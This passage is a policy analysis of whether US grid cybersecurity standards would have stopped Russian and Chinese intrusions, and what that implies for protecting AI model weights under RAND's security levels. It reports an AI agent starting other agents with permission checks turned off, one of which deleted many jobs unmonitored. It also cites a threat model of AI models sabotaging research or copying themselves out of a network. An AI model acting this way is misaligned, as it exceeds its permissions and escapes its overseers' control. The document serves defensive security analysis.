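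The assumption of independence is also doubtful. If one group uses the same method at ten utilities, discovering one break-in may lead investigators to the rest. But a method that goes unnoticed at one utility may also go unnoticed at the others. In the extreme case, the ten breaches provide only one chance of discovery, as in the last row.

Volt Typhoon kept its access to some networks for at least five years, so investigators may not yet have found a break-in from 2024. A lack of reports is therefore weaker evidence that no break-in happened in recent years than that none happened a decade ago.

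#### Attackers who never tried

Even proof that no covered system had been breached would not show that the standards had stopped anyone, because the hackers might never have tried to enter one. Unless companies report failed attempts, outsiders cannot tell whether an attack failed or never took place.

To extend the invented example, suppose there are three equally likely possibilities: the hackers never tried, they tried and failed, or they breached ten covered systems. Silence lowers the chance of ten breaches from 33% to 16% and raises each of the others to 42%. It is then slightly more likely that covered systems withstood a real attack, but the chance that nobody attacked them has risen by the same amount.

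There are reasons to doubt that state hackers ignored covered systems for more than a decade. Both groups sought information about control systems, and an attacker preparing for a war would gain the most by breaching a major control centre. But the groups may have preferred easier targets, or planned to use many small sites together. They may also have stopped at the business network after collecting what they needed to attack the control systems later.

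The standards may deserve some credit for deterrence if the hackers stayed away because covered systems looked too difficult, but not if they simply had not tried to enter them yet. Figures on failed attempts to enter covered systems would help to distinguish these explanations, even if the companies were not named.

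## Whether the required controls would have stopped the methods used

If the full CIP requirements had applied to every network the Russian and Chinese hackers entered, and every company had complied, some of the known break-ins would probably have failed. Others would have gone ahead much as they did. The rule most directly relevant to Volt Typhoon's methods does not become enforceable until October 2028.

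Judging the standards by how they would work on an office network is a little unfair. NERC wrote the full requirements for control systems, whose computers mostly exchange the same kinds of message with the same few machines. An office could not restrict its connections as tightly, because its staff have to read email and browse the web. Still, judging the standards this way separates weaknesses in the controls from gaps in their coverage.

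In the table, an edge device is a firewall, router or VPN at the boundary between a network and the internet. Multi-factor login means multi-factor authentication.

| Method | Main requirement for covered systems | Likely effect | Current low-impact rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails that steal passwords | Limits on outgoing connections (CIP-005); staff training (CIP-004) | Prevents the main technique of 2017, delays phishing in general | Limits on connections; security reminders |
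| Remote login with a stolen password | Multi-factor login (CIP-005) | Prevents the simple logins of the Russian campaign, delays better-equipped hackers | No requirement to authenticate remote users |
| Entry through a supplier's network | Multi-factor login (CIP-005); purchasing plan (CIP-013) | Delays | Controls on vendors' remote access |
| Tampered software from a supplier | Purchasing plan (CIP-013); malware protection (CIP-007) | Mostly misses the delivery, may block what follows | Malware checks on portable devices |
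| Known flaw in an edge device | Patching (CIP-007) | Prevents, but sometimes only after months | No general requirement |
| Zero-day in an edge device | No direct requirement | Misses the entry, may delay the next step | No direct requirement |
| Living off the land | Logging (CIP-007); internal monitoring from 2028 (CIP-015) | Mostly misses now, should detect some cases later | No general requirement |
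| Relay chains through hijacked routers | None | Misses | None |

### The Ukraine blackout as a test case

On December 23, 2015, hackers cut power in parts of Ukraine by taking over electricity distribution companies' computers and opening circuit breakers. Three months later, Ted Gutierrez of SANS, a security training organisation, went through the attack stage by stage and asked which CIP requirements might have helped if they had applied. He acknowledged that most similar American facilities would be exempt because they belong to the local distribution network.

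The hackers first emailed malicious Office documents to company staff. Gutierrez thought the standards probably wouldn't cover the computers that received them, although training and malware protection might have helped. The hackers then stole genuine login details from the office network and used them to reach the control systems. Gutierrez argued that CIP-005 would have been a serious obstacle at this stage. It requires remote users to use multi-factor login and to connect through an intermediate system, a separate computer between them and the control system.

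Gutierrez found possible obstacles later in the attack too. The hackers had operated the breakers through remote access to the operators' own screens, and a utility might have switched off that access under the CIP-007 rule against unneeded services. Controls on software changes might have revealed the programs that the hackers planted to wipe computers and disable equipment. But Gutierrez also found that the standards paid little attention to backup power supplies, which the hackers had reconfigured in at least one place to hamper the recovery.

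Gutierrez concluded only that similar controls "might have slowed the attackers down" or led them into a detectable mistake. Alrich (2016), in *NERC CIP and the Ukraine Attack*, agreed with the analysis and considered it nonsensical to ask whether the standards could have "prevented" the attack. But he summarised Gutierrez as finding that the attack would have been much less likely to succeed, which is stronger than what Gutierrez wrote.

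Tim Conway returned to the subject for SANS in *Looking at the Ukraine cyber-attacks through the various lenses of NERC CIP*, after reports of another possible attack on Ukraine in December 2016. He used Gutierrez's work and a presentation by Kevin Perry, of one of the regional entities, to make a chart that matched the hackers' known steps to required controls. Taken alone, the chart suggested that the standards would have stopped the attack or at least forced the hackers to change their methods.

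Conway leaned towards the view that the American grid was vulnerable to such an attack. One argument for that view was that hackers who understood a utility's defences would bring tools to overcome them. The main weakness of any such comparison, including the table above, is that it tests the controls against a past attack, while a state can study the controls before choosing its next method.

Conway also scored the text of the standards against a model that the electricity industry uses to assess its own cybersecurity. He assumed that companies carried out the requirements perfectly. At every impact level, the standards scored well on risk management and information sharing but poorly on supply chains and on managing threats and vulnerabilities. SANS has some interest in finding the standards useful because it sells courses on complying with them, so its reservations are more persuasive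 than its praise.

### Stolen passwords

The CVs the Russian group emailed in 2017 contained no malicious code, so a virus scanner had little to find. The attack worked only where an organisation let a particular kind of file-sharing traffic out to the internet. Talos, Cisco's threat research arm, pointed out that security specialists had known about that weakness for years.

CIP-005 deals well with file-sharing connections to unknown servers abroad. A utility must identify the connections it permits into and out of a covered system's perimeter, and a control system has no reason to make connections of this kind. Firewalls blocked most of the malicious activity in 2017, but they were mostly ordinary office firewalls, which the standards did not govern. Their success shows that a simple control that is easy to audit can defeat an intelligence service's chosen technique. It also shows that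 many companies had adopted the control without a CIP auditor requiring it.

Blocking one kind of traffic does not stop other kinds of phishing. DHS and FBI also described emails from the same campaign that led recipients to a web page imitating a login screen. An office has to let its staff visit websites, so a company would have to rely more on them to notice the deception. CIP-004 requires training, but training rarely works on everyone. In a hypothetical case where training cut the share of recipients who gave away their passwords from 10% to 2%, a campaign aimed at 3,300 accounts would still get the passwords to 66.

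What a thief can do with a stolen password therefore matters more. NERC's *CIP-007-6*, which covers passwords, patches and logs, requires passwords of at least eight characters where the equipment allows it. On many covered systems, users must change them at least every 15 months. Neither rule would have helped at Wolf Creek, where the hackers logged in six days after sending their emails.

Multi-factor login would probably have stopped the methods used, since every victim NCCIC described in July 2018 had an outward-facing system without it. The hackers got in through VPNs, web-based email and remote desktop connections. NCCIC asked companies to report any case in which the hackers had got past multi-factor login, which suggests it knew of few such cases or none. Four years later, CISA, the FBI and DOE published advice on the Russian campaigns, recommending multi-factor login, separation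 of office networks from control networks, and tighter management of administrators' accounts. The CIP standards already required much of this for covered systems.

The evidence is limited because NCCIC did not say how many companies with multi-factor login the hackers had tried to enter. The hackers may simply have chosen easier victims. If every company had used multi-factor login, the group would have had to find another way in, and an intelligence service could probably have found one for the targets it wanted most.

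CIP-005 also sets stricter controls on entry to the perimeter than on activity inside it. CIP-007 allows password-only login to covered systems, so it sets a minimum password length. A hacker who gets inside by another route may need only a stolen password to move around. Multi-factor login may not help if the hacker exploits a flaw in the VPN device itself, since the device may then let them in without a normal login.

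### Entry through a supplier

No CIP supply chain standard existed when the Russian group put Havex into a manufacturer's software in 2013, or when it used suppliers' networks to reach utilities in 2017. FERC approved the first one, CIP-013, in Order 850 in October 2018. The standard requires utilities to have a plan for managing cybersecurity risks when they buy equipment and services for covered systems.

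Order 850 also called for extending the rules to the firewalls and similar systems that control or monitor access to covered systems, according to NERC (2020). In May 2019 NERC recommended adding the systems that control physical access, such as the servers that manage entry to secure areas. It then drafted a new version of CIP-005 to make these changes.

A purchasing plan would have been of limited use against the methods used in 2017. A utility can ask a supplier about its security before signing a contract, but the answers may be out of date by the time of an attack. The hackers also sent thousands of emails from the Michigan construction company, which such a plan might never have covered because it did not supply control systems.

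CIP-005 offers more protection here than CIP-013. If a supplier's engineer needs multi-factor login to reach a covered system, a hacker who has stolen the engineer's password can't get in with that alone. NCCIC similarly advised utilities in 2018 not to exempt trusted partners' traffic from security checks. These measures would delay an attacker who came through a supplier, though one who took over the engineer's computer might be able to wait for the engineer to log in.

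Tampered software is harder to stop. Customers downloaded Havex from the real manufacturer's website, so checking that the supplier was genuine would not have caught it. Malware protection that relies on known patterns would also have missed Havex until someone had identified it. Perimeter controls would have had the best chance of limiting the damage, because a malicious program has difficulty sending out stolen data or receiving instructions if the control system it is in cannot connect to unknown servers.

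*Security Patch Management*, guidance from Texas RE, a regional entity that enforces the standards, treats the patching rule as a supply chain control because attackers often exploit flaws in suppliers' software. The rule works that way when the flaws are accidental, but when hackers have altered the software itself, as in the Havex and SolarWinds cases, a company that installs updates promptly may infect itself sooner than one that delays.

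### Flaws in edge devices

CIP-007 gives utilities 35 days to assess a new security patch for a covered system. They then have another 35 days to install it, write a dated plan for dealing with the flaw, or revise an existing plan. A utility could therefore wait 70 days before acting on a patch released just after an assessment. The standard doesn't limit how long a plan can run, and a senior manager can approve an extension.

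Some delay is sensible, since a faulty patch could interrupt the power supply. But under the rule, an auditor can find a company fully compliant while a serious flaw remains unpatched. The patching process also applies only to devices that have a source of patches, so a utility may have nothing to assess for a device whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates. Other requirements, such as regular vulnerability assessments, might still draw attention to that device.

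CIP-007's patching rule covers many of the devices that state hackers often attack. FERC pointed out that VPN connections count as access-control systems, which a utility must patch when they protect a covered system. At Littleton, the hackers entered through a firewall that was missing a critical security update, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Grid Communications Infrastructure* (2025). If the flaw was a year old, as one account says, a utility subject to CIP-007 should have installed the fix long before or had a written plan for managing the risk. The rule would probably have prevented that entry.

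Patching is less reliable against hackers who move quickly. The laboratory found that they often exploit flaws in edge devices soon after the flaws become public, and increasingly combine old flaws with zero-days. In Denmark in 2023, hackers used a known flaw in Zyxel firewalls to break into at least 11 energy companies. About two weeks later, a second wave of attacks used undisclosed flaws. Prompt patching could have stopped the first wave but not the second, though a company following the CIP timetable might still have been within its 70 days when the first wave hit.

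Volt Typhoon also uses zero-days. When no patch exists, a utility has to rely on its other defences to contain the hacker. Closing unneeded services leaves fewer flaws to exploit, and separating networks limits how far a hacker can go from a compromised firewall. These controls may slow a hacker down, but one who takes over a device that administrators trust starts with a strong advantage.

Patching does more against less capable attackers. In 2019 someone exploited a known flaw in an internet-facing Cisco firewall at sPower, an independent power producer. The company's firewalls kept rebooting over 12 hours, which interrupted communications with its generation sites for five minutes at a time. The sites kept producing electricity, but sPower had difficulty monitoring and directing them. The laboratory describes this as the first cyberattack to affect the operation of the American grid. The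 attacker was probably scanning for vulnerable devices and may not have known what sPower was. Installing the patch would have prevented the attack.

No CIP requirement covers the home routers and other hijacked devices through which Volt Typhoon relays its traffic, because utilities do not own them. CIP-005 does require monitoring for malicious communications where traffic enters the perimeter of many covered systems, but a list of suspicious addresses is little help when the hackers assemble a new chain of relays for each operation. The relays hide the hackers' location but do not give them access to a utility's systems, so multi-factor login is just as much of an obstacle wherever they appear to be.

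### Intruders who look like staff

Once Volt Typhoon has an administrator's password, it uses the network's own tools. CIP-007 requires utilities to log successful logins, failed logins and any malicious code they detect. It requires alerts only for detected malicious code and logging failures, and lets the utility decide whether other events need one. A hacker who logs in with a real account and installs no malware may therefore appear in the logs without triggering an alert.

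Someone has to read the logs to find such a hacker. CIP-007 requires utilities to review a summary or sample of them at least every 15 days for high-impact systems, but has no equivalent requirement for medium-impact systems. A reviewer would also have to recognise that someone else had logged in as a real employee, and Volt Typhoon studies its victims' habits to make that difficult.

Logs may not survive long enough to help an investigation. Utilities must keep them for 90 days at high-impact systems and medium-impact control centres, where technically feasible. The hackers entered Littleton's network in February 2023, at least 262 days before the FBI called on November 17. A utility that kept its logs for exactly 90 days would have deleted the record of the break-in more than five months before the call.

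#### Monitoring inside the perimeter

FERC identified this weakness in Order 887, issued in January 2023. Under the existing standards, utilities treated people with authorised access as trustworthy, although someone using that access could still be a threat. An intruder inside the perimeter could gain an administrator's powers and move between devices undetected. FERC later cited an exercise in which a CISA "red team", which imitates attackers to test an organisation's defences, avoided detection partly because the organisation's network monitoring was insufficient.

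The resulting standard, CIP-015-1, requires utilities to collect data on traffic inside the perimeter, look for unusual activity and decide whether it needs a response. They must keep the relevant data long enough to investigate, and they must protect it from deletion or alteration. That last requirement matters because both the Russian and Chinese groups delete records of their activity.

Such monitoring ought to work better in a control network than in an office. If a substation controller normally communicates with three machines, a connection from a fourth stands out. But the utility decides what counts as unusual. The industry's trade associations warned FERC that wider monitoring could produce so many false alarms that staff would start ignoring them. FERC replied that utilities could set thresholds for alerts and define a baseline of normal activity. That is a reasonable answer to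 false alarms, but a high threshold also makes it easier for a patient intruder to avoid triggering an alert.

The half-installed sensors at Littleton helped only in the investigation. Monitoring under CIP-015-1 would at least make the damage easier to assess, and it should also shorten some intrusions.

The need may be greater than the confirmed cases suggest. Idaho National Laboratory wrote that Volt Typhoon had copied databases of usernames and scrambled passwords at multiple American utilities, then moved to systems that managed substation communications and control centre operations. In the 2024 advisory, the agencies confirmed movement into a control system at only one unnamed victim. The laboratory did not name the utilities or give the systems' impact ratings, so its account does not establish that the hackers entered a covered system, although control centres are among the most likely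 places to find one.

### The same methods at low-impact sites

The current rules for low-impact systems would have done much less. A utility must limit connections into and out of these sites, which could have blocked the file-sharing method used in 2017. It must also have some control over vendors' remote access. But it has no general obligation to patch its equipment, so Littleton could have left its firewall vulnerable without breaking the rules.

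Utilities must also reduce the risk that laptops and other portable devices bring malicious code into a low-impact system. NERC's *Errata and Supplemental Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2025) notes that the requirement covers devices that outsiders manage, and that utilities can choose among several ways to check them. The precaution is sensible, but none of the well-documented Russian and Chinese break-ins at American energy companies began with a portable device.

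The controls that FERC approved in March 2026 close an obvious gap by requiring utilities to authenticate remote users, but an intruder with a stolen password may still meet that requirement. The multi-factor login that NERC's roadmap recommended would address the method that the Russian group used.

### How quickly the rules changed

FERC responded quickly to the lack of information about attempted intrusions. It issued Order 848 in July 2018, four months after DHS and the FBI publicly blamed Russia, and told NERC to broaden incident-reporting requirements. NERC's annual report for 2024 listed three incidents involving the high-voltage grid, two of which were attempts to compromise access-control systems outside the perimeter.

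Figures like these on failed attacks could help to show whether the standards work. But more than 1,600 organisations must follow them, and it is hard to believe that only three faced a reportable attack in a year when Volt Typhoon was active. More likely, utilities do not notice most attempts, or most attempts do not reach the systems for which reporting is compulsory.

The supply chain rules came later relative to the threat. FERC issued Order 850 seven months after the March 2018 alert, but about five years after customers began to download Havex. The rules on internal monitoring took longer still:

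| Step | Date | Months since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| FERC orders a monitoring standard (Order 887) | January 19, 2023 | – |
| NERC submits CIP-015-1 | June 24, 2024 | 17 |
| FERC approves it (Order 907) | June 26, 2025 | 12 |
| Monitoring becomes mandatory at covered control centres | October 1, 2028 | 39 |
| Monitoring extends to the control centres' access systems (CIP-015-2) | October 1, 2029 | 12 |
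| Monitoring extends to other medium-impact sites with outside connections | October 1, 2030 | 12 |
| Monitoring extends to those sites' access systems | October 1, 2031 | 12 |

The later dates come from Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2*, which explains the standard FERC approved on August 10, 2026. The access systems include firewalls, login servers and the computers that control doors.

The first monitoring requirement becomes enforceable ten years and six and a half months after the alert of March 15, 2018, and five years and four months after Microsoft disclosed Volt Typhoon on May 24, 2023. Utilities could lawfully go without internal monitoring for that long after the public had learned about the hackers. These intervals do not show that either event led to the rule. FERC had issued Order 887 four months before Microsoft's disclosure.

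More than half of the delay is time for utilities to prepare. NERC took 17 months to write and submit CIP-015-1, and FERC took another 12 to approve it. The remaining 39 months are for utilities to decide what to monitor, buy and install equipment, and find people who can interpret the results.

In November 2024 NERC was also working on 82 outstanding instructions from FERC, and it asked for at least 12 months to extend the monitoring standard to access systems. The trade associations wanted NERC to set its own deadline. They also opposed the extension itself, citing tight budgets, supply problems and staff shortages, and asked FERC to have NERC first study whether hackers were targeting these systems. FERC refused because it thought the threat was already well established, and it set a 12-month deadline. It approved the extended standard less than 14 months after issuing Order 907, so the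 process can move faster when FERC insists.

An attacker can abandon a method within days of its exposure, while a utility may spend years preparing to comply with a rule written in response. Volt Typhoon began using a new relay system before the US government had disrupted its old one.

### The case for slow rules

A mandatory standard can be useful even if it lags behind the hackers. Most organisations remain vulnerable to old methods for years after specialists work out how to stop them, as the file-sharing trick showed. Dragos reported in 2026 that only 46% of the industrial environments it assessed had adequate network monitoring. The company sells monitoring equipment and did not limit the figure to electric utilities, but if the true proportion among utilities is close to that, a rule that takes effect in 2028 will still change a great deal.

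Consultation can also prevent serious mistakes, because engineers who run a substation may be more likely than a regulator in Washington to know that a proposed control would interfere with equipment. The trade associations' complaint about false alarms had some merit, even if FERC thought they had exaggerated it.

Companies can act before the deadline. According to Dragos' *NERC CIP-015-1 Is Approved*, Dominion Energy already monitors 450 substations in three states and more than 16,000 devices. Dominion is a Dragos customer, so the example is also an advertisement, but it shows that a utility can install such monitoring years early. Conway also knew of companies that applied one set of CIP controls to all their systems, regardless of impact rating.

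Small utilities benefit less from the freedom to act before a rule requires it. Dominion built a dedicated security operations centre for its industrial equipment, while Littleton needed CISA's help just to design a new network. Voluntary measures therefore tend to improve security at companies that already have money and expertise, and the others may not act until the rule requires them to.

NERC has tried to write standards that need less frequent revision. In its 2025 petition, it admitted that some of the concepts in its standards had been "relatively unchanged for over two decades". The revised standards more often state what a utility must achieve and let it choose the method. For example, they require a utility to permit only the network communications it needs, without prescribing a particular kind of checkpoint. The utility could then adopt better technology without waiting for NERC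 to rewrite the rule.

The revised standards should help, but NERC filed them in July 2024 and they do not become binding until July 2028. They will also make auditing harder. An auditor can easily check whether a company assessed its patches every 35 days. Judging whether an unfamiliar design keeps out unnecessary traffic takes more technical skill, and two competent auditors might disagree.

### Which attackers the controls would stop

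The full requirements would probably stop most attackers who depend on known flaws and poorly protected logins, including opportunists like the one who disrupted sPower. They would probably also have stopped much of what the Russian group did in 2017. The group belonged to a major intelligence service, but the break-ins that investigators described relied on stolen passwords, free tools and systems without multi-factor login. If the companies had applied the CIP controls to their offices, the group would have needed better methods or would have had fewer victims.

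The controls would probably have kept Volt Typhoon from entering Littleton's network the way it did, but not from using a zero-day instead. Research on the group's other campaigns shows that it has zero-days. Each use of one risks exposing the flaw to investigators, so the group might have decided that a small-town utility was not worth the risk. It would be less likely to decide that about a major control centre.

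If a state wants a target badly enough, the controls mainly make the intrusion slower and more expensive. Each extra step, such as stealing a second form of identification or finding an unknown flaw, gives the hackers another chance to make a mistake. Those mistakes help the utility only if someone notices them, and under current rules that depends largely on whether the company has chosen to monitor activity inside its own network.

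## How far the comparison with AI developers holds

Slowing hackers down helps a utility a lot, because the utility can still remove them while they are exploring the network, before they cut anyone's power. It helps an AI developer less, because a foreign state that has copied a model's weights keeps them even after its hackers are removed from the network.

The same governments threaten utilities and AI developers, and could use many of the same methods against both, so the utilities' experience is relevant. But relying on it would probably lead readers to underestimate the defences that a rich company could build and to overestimate the chance of catching an intruder in time.

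### What a thief would gain

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) explained that the weights deserve special protection because they are the product of all the data, computing power and research that went into a model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

A thief could skip those costs. Running a stolen model would take computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to work it out from the weights. The developer could no longer restrict or monitor how anyone used the stolen copy.

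### Where the two defence problems differ

| | Utility | AI developer | The utility record as a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to prevent | Disruption, which an intruder may put off for years | Copying, which is permanent | Too hopeful |
| Sign that an attack succeeded | A blackout | Possibly none | Too hopeful |
| Access to the protected systems | Mostly a few machines with regular patterns | Many staff, suppliers and AI agents | Too hopeful |
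| Organisations | More than 1,600, many of them small | A few, mostly rich | Too gloomy |
| Equipment | Some of it decades old | Newer and often replaced | Mostly too gloomy |
| What to protect | Control systems at thousands of sites | Files that take up terabytes | Too gloomy |

The hackers spent about ten months in Littleton's network, but no customer lost power, and the utility could rebuild and keep operating. An AI developer with a similar intrusion would have to assume that the hackers had copied everything they could reach. It could not undo the theft, although a stolen model loses value as better ones appear.

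Hackers prepositioning for a war also have to keep their access until it starts, and every return visit gives someone another chance to notice them, whereas hackers who steal data can leave once they have copied it.

The theft may also go unnoticed. SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024 that a skilled attacker could enter, copy the weights and leave without altering the original file. A rival company might later reveal the theft by releasing a suspiciously similar model, but an intelligence service could keep its copy secret. A developer that has never detected a theft therefore has less reason for confidence than a utility that has never had a blackout.

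The size of a model's weights helps the defender. An intruder could copy a two-terabyte model in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, but would need about six months if the developer capped outgoing traffic at one megabit per second. Utilities can't protect passwords and wiring diagrams this way, because those files are small enough to email.

Anthropic included limits on outgoing traffic in the protections it introduced in 2025. Such a limit works only if it covers every copy of the weights and every route out, and if someone notices the intruder before the copying is complete. Volt Typhoon stayed at Littleton for more than six months.

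Access is harder to control on a developer's computing clusters than in a substation. Researchers use the weights for experiments, and customers send requests to the finished model all day. RAND argued that most users do not need to read the full weights, so a developer can let them work through an interface that prevents copying. But in May 2025, a speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Security* said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops.

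AI agents add another kind of user. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic reported that an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic was not monitoring them and discovered the problem because of the deletions. It has since added controls that would very likely have kept the permission checks on. If an agent had instead read a sensitive file, it might have gone unnoticed, though a limit on outgoing traffic could still have kept the file inside the network.

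AI developers have far more money than a utility like Littleton. They also replace their hardware and software often, so they can add protections without waiting decades for old devices to wear out. But rapid change has its own risks, as when the agents skipped their permission checks because nobody had revisited the old instructions.

### RAND's attacker categories and security levels

Much of the debate about AI developers' security uses terms from RAND's 2024 report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, among others. They divided hacking operations into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level (SL) for each. A company at a given level should probably be able to stop operations in the matching category or below.

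| Security level | Operations it should stop | Approximate upper limit of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies (OC4) | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
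| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies (OC5) | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

To decide what each level requires, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights. They include exploiting unpatched software, bribing staff, placing a spy in a job and breaking in with weapons. Experts estimated how feasible each method was for each category of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company. RAND then assigned defences against each method to the lowest level whose matching category of attacker could plausibly use it.

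Eight of the methods were probably infeasible for the first three categories of attacker but feasible for state agencies. The experts disagreed more about the strongest attackers than about the weaker ones, so the requirements for SL4 and SL5 are less certain.

The categories describe operations rather than countries. Volt Typhoon works for a powerful state, but it spread its efforts across many victims, and at Littleton it needed only an unpatched firewall and a stolen password. Keeping out that operation would not show that a company could withstand 1,000 experts working for years. China might put much more effort into stealing a leading model than into entering a small-town utility. In this respect, the known utility intrusions are too optimistic a guide to the attacks an AI developer could face.

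US intelligence agencies judged that several foreign services could penetrate and disrupt infrastructure, and RAND concluded from this that the sector's requirements and resources were not enough to keep foreign states out consistently. That conclusion covers many industries with weaker rules than the grid's, so it does not establish that the full CIP requirements failed.

Later work has widened the framework. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies it to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, with 44 methods of attack and a separate set of five levels. A draft standard for SL5 also covers research, software, and the data that goes into and comes out of a model. Its *Threat model* treats AI models as insiders that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the network.

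AI may also be making the attacker categories out of date. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes hackers using AI to attack more targets, faster and with fewer resources. RAND defined its categories partly by people, time and money. If ten hackers with AI can now do what once took a much larger team, defences that stopped ten professionals in 2024 may no longer be enough.

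### The level developers have reached

Anthropic does not claim it can keep out the strongest state attackers. In its August 2026 report, the company placed sophisticated insiders, and state hackers who chain together new zero-days, outside the scope of its AI Safety Level 3 protections (Anthropic's own standard, separate from RAND's SL3). It added that no leading AI developer met the higher standard of protecting against these attackers.

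The report listed ten protections for the weights, including hardware security keys, separate network segments and two-person approval for access. Six of the ten came with caveats that Anthropic removed from the public version, so outsiders cannot tell which protections have known limits.

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the two companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

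Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), which also noted that Reuters could not verify the newspaper's story. Reviewers without inside access could miss defences as well as weaknesses, so the exact rating is uncertain. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis published on Substack, puts the leading companies broadly at SL3, a slightly more generous rating than Rosen's.

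None of these assessments puts a developer at SL4 or SL5. The evidence is strongest for Anthropic, because it had little to gain by understating its own security. The evidence for OpenAI rests mainly on Rosen and the newspaper's unnamed sources.

### Known thefts and intrusions

No state is publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a leading model. The clearest state-linked theft of AI secrets involved an employee, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the US Department of Justice, Ding copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft would do so.

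Other cases had no known link to a state:

- In 2023 a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology.
- A Meta model leaked in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. RAND counted at least one of these as the irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.
- In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain a digital key to its models, including the advanced Mythos Preview.
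- In September 2026 three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, as CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported.

The contractors could use Mythos Preview but did not obtain its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it. By then, the contractors had had access for about two weeks. An outside tip had alerted the company, and Littleton's warning had also come from outside.

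The Hacktron break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). The break-in does not show that the researchers could have reached the model weights. But if three people at a small firm could get in, an intelligence service probably could too.

The lack of a confirmed theft by state hackers is weak evidence that none has taken place. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. The problem is worse for AI developers than for covered systems at utilities, because a theft can happen without causing any damage that would draw attention to it.

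### Distillation

A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, the rival collects the model's answers to many questions and trains its own model on them. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that Chinese AI companies were doing this to leading American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

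Later that month OpenAI said it had disrupted a coordinated campaign against its models and linked a core part of it to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. Even if OpenAI is right, Moonshot's involvement wouldn't show that the Chinese government directed the campaign.

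Distillation produces an imitation rather than an exact copy, and the imitator still has to pay for training. Anthropic considers an attack successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and yields a real improvement in areas such as coding or hacking. The company gives users summaries of a model's reasoning, which are less useful for training than the full text. It concedes that its defences are "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

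Distillation has no equivalent at utilities, since nobody can reconstruct a power plant's control system from the electricity it supplies. A standard modelled on the CIP rules would do little to stop it, because the attacker can use the service as a customer. Blocking distillation could give attackers more reason to steal the weights, as Anthropic acknowledges.

### Why developers might do better than utilities

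Developers can design new buildings and networks around the weights, whereas a utility has to protect thousands of existing substations. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running finished models. Engineers would split the systems into strictly separate parts, use one-way data links, and prove mathematically that the most important components meet their specifications.

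The draft SL5 standard takes a similar approach. Its *Security architecture* would confine each protected store of weights to a single facility. Physical limits on outgoing traffic would prevent theft "even if other security measures fail". Connections between facilities would need encryption devices from two suppliers, so a back door in one supplier's product would not be enough to expose the data. This would protect against a compromised encryption supplier much better than a purchasing questionnaire would.

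If developers built such facilities, the utilities' flat networks, old passwords and unfinished patches would be weak evidence of how well the weights were protected. More than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, are already working on a plan for SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In 2025 the think tank IFP published a proposal for a national effort to reach the same level. The draft standard aims to keep SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, so companies have to start planning buildings and buying hardware now.

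But a secure design can make a company less productive. RAND's facilities would have limited connectivity and fixed software, which would suit a finished model better than researchers who change their code every day. Rosen said that protecting the companies against states would require isolating systems, tightening control over suppliers and restricting employees' access. These measures could slow the development of new models, so a company has a commercial reason to put them off.

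Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought AI developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more". She saw a mismatch between their warnings about AI and their spending on cybersecurity. But heavy spending does not guarantee security, and RAND listed US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that had suffered severe breaches despite it.

### Why they might do worse

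The advantage of having few sites is already shrinking. Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing capacity at several providers whose security varies. It also expects AI to strengthen attackers faster than companies can improve their defences.

Moving the weights into a secure building would still leave much of a developer's knowledge outside. RAND points out that someone can pass on an important technique in a brief conversation or learn one by glancing at a screen. A foreign state with enough computing power could use such techniques to build its own model. Utilities have the same problem with the documents and passwords on their office networks.

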